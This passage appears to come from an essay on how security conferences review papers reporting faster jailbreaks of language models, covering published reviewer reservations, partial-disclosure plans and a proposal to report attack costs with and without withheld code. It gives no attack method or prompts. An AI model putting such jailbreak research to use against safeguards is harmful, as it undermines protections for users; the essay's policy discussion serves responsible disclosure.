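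IEEE S&P could also accept a paper and publish its reservations. It prints a short review alongside each accepted paper, listing the committee's reasons for accepting it and any remaining concerns, and authors can reply. The committee could say in its review of a paper on a faster jailbreak that the authors had not shown whether attackers or defenders would gain more. Readers would see the objection, but it would not stop anyone from using the attack.

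The partial plan probably satisfies both conferences, but it may do little for safety, because the code alone gives attackers most of the saving. A reviewer would find nothing missing if they checked only whether the group had warned the developer, discussed harm and withheld something dangerous.

Neither conference asks authors to report what an attack costs with the best existing tool, what it costs with the new one, or how much of the saving would remain if they withheld the code, the prompts or the method. The group could report these figures in a few lines, and it has already measured the first two to support its claim of a tenfold improvement.
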